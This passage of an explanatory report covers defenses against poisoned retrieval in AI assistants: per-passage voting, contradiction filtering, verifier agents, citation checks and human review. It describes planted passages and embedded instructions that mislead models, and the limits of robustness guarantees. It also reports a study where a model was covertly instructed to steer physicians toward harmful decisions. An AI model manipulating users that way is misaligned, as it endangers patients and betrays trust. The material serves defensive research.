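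In the earlier hospital example, 30 of every 10,000 questions bring in a false document. The warning would stop the model from adopting about 7 falsehoods (30 × 0.22) but make it wrongly reject about 199 true documents (9,970 × 0.02). It would be worthwhile only if adopting a falsehood were at least 30 times as harmful as rejecting a true document.

A warning is better suited to the imaginary law firm's old briefs. If 4% of them contain an invented case, that is well above the 0.9% break-even, though still below 8%. Most of the intensive care notes with copied text contained an error, but a note with one false line also contains many true ones. A hospital should therefore count the individual facts its advice depends on rather than whole notes.

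Attaching a warning to particular sources therefore makes more sense than putting one in every prompt. Before using a warning on a source where only 0.3% of documents are false, the hospital would need good evidence that it rarely causes the model to reject true documents. Even if following a false document does ten times as much harm as rejecting a true one, the warning could add no more than about 0.66 percentage points of over-rejection before it did more harm than good. By the rule of three, showing that it stays under this limit would take about 450 trials with true documents and no extra rejections.

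A skeptical prompt should exempt drug allergy records, because dismissing a true allergy record is more dangerous than believing a false one. If wrongly dismissing a record is ten times as harmful as wrongly believing it, the harm ratio h is 0.1, and the warning reduces expected harm only when more than about 48% of such records are false.

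## Checking the answer before anyone acts on it

A model can repeat a falsehood even when prompted to be careful, so the finished answer needs checking. Software can compare answers drawn from different passages, test the advice against fixed rules, or have a second model review it. A person usually makes the final decision. Each check needs some information from outside the false document.

### Answering from each passage separately

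In ordinary RAG, the model reads all the retrieved passages together, so one persuasive falsehood can change how it treats the rest. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduced RobustRAG, in which the model answers the question separately from each passage or small group of passages, replying "I don't know" if the text doesn't help. Software then combines these answers, and each false passage can corrupt only one of them.

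For multiple-choice questions, the software counts votes. Free text is harder because two answers can state the same fact in different words, so one version of RobustRAG counts how many answers contain each keyword, ignoring repeats within an answer. The model then writes a final answer from the common keywords, without seeing the passages again.

The refund question from the earlier toy ranking shows how a vote works. The real limit is $500, and the false one is $5,000.

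| Retrieved passages | Votes for $500 | Votes for $5,000 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four genuine, one false | 4 | 1 | $500 |
| Two genuine, three copies of one false memo | 2 | 3 | $5,000 |
| The same five, with one vote per source | 2 | 1 | $500 |
| One false, four that don't mention the limit | 0 | 1 | $5,000 |

The third row assumes that the two genuine passages have different sources. If both were copied from the refund policy, the vote would be tied at one each. Counting by source also requires a record of where each passage came from, because the software can't always detect a reworded copy.

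Copies weaken a vote even without an attacker. Suppose each source is right 90% of the time and all wrong sources give the same wrong answer. A majority of five independent sources is then right with probability

0.9⁵ + 5 × 0.9⁴ × 0.1 + 10 × 0.9³ × 0.1² ≈ 0.991

If three of the five passages are copies of one source, that source decides every vote, and the majority is right only 90% of the time. Clinicians copy so much text that a vote among passages from a patient's record could easily have this problem.

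### What a robustness guarantee promises

For some questions, Xiang and colleagues could prove that RobustRAG's answer stays correct whatever an attacker writes in a limited number of passages. The proof for a simple vote is short. Suppose the system retrieves k passages and the attacker controls k′ of them. Let V₁ and V₂ be the votes for the two leading answers among the genuine passages. The winner can't change if

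V₁ − V₂ > k′

because each planted passage adds at most one vote to the runner-up. With one planted passage and four genuine ones that agree, the margin is 4, which is greater than 1. With two planted passages it is 3, which is still greater than 2. With three it is only 2, and the guarantee is gone.

In tests with ten passages, one of them planted, Xiang and colleagues could guarantee correct answers to 69% to 71% of multiple-choice questions and 26% to 38% of short-answer questions, depending on the model. Actual attacks succeeded at most 15% of the time, since real attackers don't always find the worst possible text. The guarantee fell to zero when half the passages were planted. Answering took 1.2 to 3.7 times as long as with ordinary RAG. The tested models are now old, but the voting rule works the same way with any model.

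The guarantee holds only for a limited number of false passages, so it fails when one false source produces too many of them. It also can't help when only one record exists. If a single laboratory result gives a patient's potassium level, no other record can outweigh it if it is wrong. Xiang and colleagues acknowledge that the method needs useful genuine passages to outnumber false ones, and that otherwise even a person reading the same passages couldn't answer reliably.

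Answering from each passage separately also works badly for some legal and medical questions. In the earlier appeal example, a model that read each rule separately would give two deadlines. A vote would treat them as competing answers, although a lawyer needs both rules to see which applies. RobustRAG's tests didn't include questions that require several passages.

### Two later versions

*ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) also has the model answer from each document separately, but uses the answers only to decide which documents to keep. A second, smaller model marks each pair of answers that contradict each other. The software then finds the largest set of documents whose answers don't contradict each other and gives that set to the main model, which can then combine the documents.

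The table shows the percentage of questions from Natural Questions that GPT-4o mini answered correctly with ten passages. The attacks embedded an instruction in one passage. Shen and colleagues report similar trends for planted falsehoods.

| Method | No attack | Attack in first passage | Attack in tenth passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RAG | 66.6 | 31.2 | 41.0 |
| RobustRAG | 60.4 | 57.6 | 59.4 |
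| ReliabilityRAG | 66.0 | 59.6 | 65.4 |

When there was no attack, ReliabilityRAG kept nearly all of the accuracy that RobustRAG lost. The difference was larger for written biographies, where ReliabilityRAG scored 80 out of 100 and RobustRAG scored 61.

Its main theorem assumes that at most a fifth of the documents are false and that the smaller model rarely misjudges a contradiction. When two sets of documents are the same size, the method prefers the one with higher-ranked documents. That is reasonable for web search, where a high rank is hard to get. In a company's own corpus, rank may measure only similarity to the question, and planted passages can rank highest, as they did in PoisonedRAG. The method may also miss a deleted drug warning, since a guideline without the warning doesn't openly contradict a complete one.

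Tan, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *PRA-RAG*, avoid generating a separate answer for each passage. Their software forms every combination of n passages from the K retrieved, turns each combination into a vector, and picks the one at the center of the smallest region that holds more than half of them. If ε passages are false, the guarantee requires clean combinations to be the majority:

C(K − ε, n) > ½ × C(K, n)

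Here C(K, n) is the number of ways to choose n passages from K. Ten passages make 45 pairs. If two passages are false, 28 pairs are clean, which is a majority. If three are false, only 21 pairs are clean. With groups of three, even two false passages are enough to lose the majority, because only 56 of the 120 groups are clean.

On one question set with 20% of the retrieved passages poisoned, PRA-RAG cut attack success to 1% and answered 71% of questions correctly. But its guarantee only limits how far the combined vector can move, which doesn't show that the answer is right. Patil found that changing a number barely moves a passage's vector. A dangerous change to a dose could therefore stay within such a limit.

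### Fixed rules and second models

For some advice, a fixed rule is simpler than a vote. When the assistant recommends a drug, ordinary software can look up the patient's allergies and current medicines and block a dangerous combination. The rule gives the same result every time, and persuasive wording in a document can't change it.

The rule still depends on the accuracy of its lists. Suppose a false discharge note says that a patient has no allergies, and the assistant recommends amoxicillin, a type of penicillin. The rule will catch the error if a separately maintained allergy list includes penicillin, but not if someone has updated that list to match the false note.

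*Many-to-One Adversarial Consensus* (Bashir, Han and Shamszaman, 2025) tested a verifier, an extra AI agent that compared prescriptions with guidelines. An AI doctor answered 50 questions about common diseases while four other agents all recommended the same wrong treatment. Without the verifier, the doctor's prescriptions were wrong 98% to 100% of the time, depending on its instructions. Adding the verifier made them all correct.

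The verifier's perfect score mostly reflects the study's design. Bashir and colleagues acknowledge that the verifier relied on the test's own correct answers. A hospital's verifier would first have to find the right guideline and decide whether it fits the patient. The test also counted any departure from one answer as harmful, even a different dose. Its answer for high blood pressure was lisinopril. Doctors have several good first choices and avoid lisinopril in pregnancy, so a verifier that accepted only lisinopril could cause harm.

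A second model can review advice that no fixed rule covers, but it may accept the same falsehood as the first. In the Mount Sinai study, models accepted 46% of false statements in discharge notes. If two models judged independently at that rate, both would accept about 21% of the false statements (0.46 × 0.46). If they accepted exactly the same statements, the figure would stay at 46%. The real figure is probably in between, because models learn from similar text and tend to accept the same falsehoods.

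The first model's answer can also influence the reviewer. In *Clinician input steers frontier AI models toward both accurate and harmful decisions*, Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026) showed models a clinician's reasoning about difficult cases. Wrong reasoning made 14 of the 21 model versions less accurate. A reviewer that reads a false document along with a confident answer based on it has two misleading inputs.

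A second model is a better check if it answers the question before it sees the first answer, using a different source where one exists. For a dose, that source could be the approved drug guide. If the two answers differ, the application can show both to the user. If a potassium level has only one record, the useful check is to call the laboratory or repeat the test.

### Checking whether a cited case supports a claim

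Models can also check citations. In *When Citations Mislead?*, Demir and Canbaz (2026) built a benchmark called PARCEL from 85 decisions of New York's highest court. It has 3,396 short claims of the kind lawyers put in brackets after a citation to explain what the case decided. A quarter of the claims are supported by the cited decision, half contradict it, and the rest add something it doesn't mention. Seven models read each full decision and classified the claims.

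The table shows how often five of the models wrongly accepted a claim as supported.

| Model | Claims that contradict the decision | Claims the decision doesn't mention |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 3.4% | 3.7% |
| GLM-4.7 | 1.2% | 9.6% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 2.4% | 8.3% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 6.7% | 13.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 4.4% | 48.8% |

Across the seven models, the averages were 4.3% and 15.4%. Missing support is harder to detect because the model has to check the whole decision to confirm that nothing in it supports the claim. The hardest claims mentioned a relevant precedent that the decision never cited, and the models classified only 72% of these correctly.

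Gemini may lead partly because Gemini 3 Flash extracted the example claims from real briefs and apparently wrote the test claims too. Some labels are also debatable. One claim described a conviction for leaving the scene of an injury accident, while the decision gave only the statute number. Demir and Canbaz counted the claim as unsupported, but many lawyers would accept it.

They suggest that combining models could greatly reduce errors, but their counts offer little support for a simple vote. At least four of the seven models were wrong on 4.65% of the claims, and at least five were wrong on 2.21%. A vote would therefore be wrong on between 2.2% and 4.7% of the claims, while Gemini alone was wrong on about 3%.

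The check still looks useful for a law firm. Suppose 50 of 1,000 claims add something the cited case doesn't mention. At the average rates, a model would catch about 42 of them and wrongly flag about 21 of the 950 good claims. Two thirds of its flags would be correct, a far higher share than for the contract guards in the earlier example.

But an answer that accurately cites a forged regulation, a guideline with a wrong dose or an overruled judgment still passes this check, because the cited text supports the claim. A model that relies only on the supplied text, as the benchmark requires, has no basis for rejecting the claim.

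Whether a check catches an error depends on which source the software uses. Suppose an old brief misstates what a real case decided, and the assistant copies the error. The claim will pass if the software checks it against the brief, but it should fail if the software checks it against the judgment itself, fetched from an official database. The software should also check whether the judgment is still good law.

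### How often physicians follow wrong advice

Many organizations rely on a person to catch what the software misses. In *Subversion of clinical judgment by conversational artificial intelligence*, Barrit, Salvagno and colleagues (2026) tested this safeguard with 225 physicians from 42 countries. The physicians worked through cases in neurocritical care, their own field, with help from an AI model. The researchers had secretly instructed the model to steer them toward harmful choices in some cases and correct ones in others.

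The share of harmful decisions rose from 2% with the helpful version to 49% with the harmful one, and the share of correct decisions fell from 83% to 25%. Experience did not clearly protect the physicians. Of the 190 physicians who made a harmful decision with the harmful version, 141 reported nothing unusual about it. Only two physicians in the study reported suspecting systematic steering or manipulation.

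The experiment used no false documents. A model that merely repeats a false record may be less persuasive than one instructed to mislead, but a physician who checks the record will find that it supports the model's answer.

A smaller trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, tested ordinary wrong advice.

All 44 participants in this trial were physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training in AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers put errors in three of the six recommendations.

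Physicians who received error-free recommendations chose the right diagnosis 90.5% of the time, compared with 76.1% for those whose recommendations contained errors in three cases. If the whole 14.4-point gap came from those three cases, accuracy on them fell by about 29 points. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of participants consulted the recommendations. Dividing 29 by 0.7 suggests that the errors misled those who looked about 41% of the time. The trial's adjusted gap of 18.3 points would give about 52%.

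Less experienced readers may do worse. *Can Physicians Still Verify AI?* (Ashoo, 2026) describes a study in which junior clinicians found only 15.8% of the invented statements in medical information written by GPT-4o. They did no better when the stakes were higher.

These results can replace the made-up figure in the earlier risk calculation, which assumed that readers miss half of the errors. In that example, 13.8 bad answers per 10,000 questions reached a reader.

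| Basis for the estimate | Errors missed | Bad answers missed, per 10,000 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Original assumption | 50% | 6.9 |
| AI-trained physicians | 41% | 5.7 |
| Physicians steered by a harmful model | 49% | 6.8 |
| Junior clinicians | 84% | 11.6 |

The three studies measured different things, so the table gives only a plausible range. Still, the original assumption was not too pessimistic.

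The court cases in Charlotin's database show that lawyers' review can fail, but we can't calculate a failure rate from them because nobody counts the errors that lawyers fix before filing.

### Making human review more useful

The physician studies show more about what fails to protect readers than about what helps. Ashoo writes that AI training made no difference in the Pakistani trial, but every participant had the training, so the trial shows only that 20 hours of it wasn't enough to protect them.

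Telling physicians that advice comes from AI may not make them more careful. In a randomized study, internal medicine faculty adopted advice at nearly the same rate whether they believed it came from AI or a human specialist, according to *Doctors Trust AI Consultation Advice as Much as Human Advice, Study Finds* (2026).

Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, found that misleading AI explanations lowered the diagnostic accuracy of 111 medical students, while correct explanations did not significantly improve it.

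Seeing bad results may not be enough to make people reject wrong AI advice. *Врачи продолжали доверять ошибочным подсказкам искусственного интеллекта вопреки данным о выздоровлении* (Khusainov, 2026) describes two online experiments in which 223 physicians treated fictional patients with a new drug. An AI system classified each patient as more or less likely to benefit, and the physicians then learned whether the patient had recovered. They often followed wrong classifications even though the results contradicted them. In one experiment, they failed to notice that the drug didn't work at all.

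Physicians may also have a legal reason to go along with AI. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports research suggesting that physicians could be more likely to lose a malpractice suit if they disagree with AI. A hospital that wants physicians to actually check AI advice should therefore make it easy for them to record why they rejected it.

Ashoo divides verification into checking that the sources exist and contain the claims, that the model interpreted them correctly, and that the conclusion follows and fits the patient. Software can do much of the first check, which leaves people more time for the other two. But an answer based on a poisoned document can pass all three, so reviewers also need to check whether the source is genuine and current, and whether it matches a separate record.

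The screen could show the key fact beside its source, date and any conflicting value. For a serious decision, it could also have the physician give a provisional answer before it shows the model's. Both ideas are sensible, but a hospital should test them on its own staff before relying on them.

Suppose reviewers in a training exercise see 50 answers with known errors, mixed with correct ones. If they catch 30, the detection rate is 60%, with a 95% interval of about 46% to 72%. The hospital can then repeat the exercise with the new display, using different answers of similar difficulty. It should also count how often reviewers reject correct advice.
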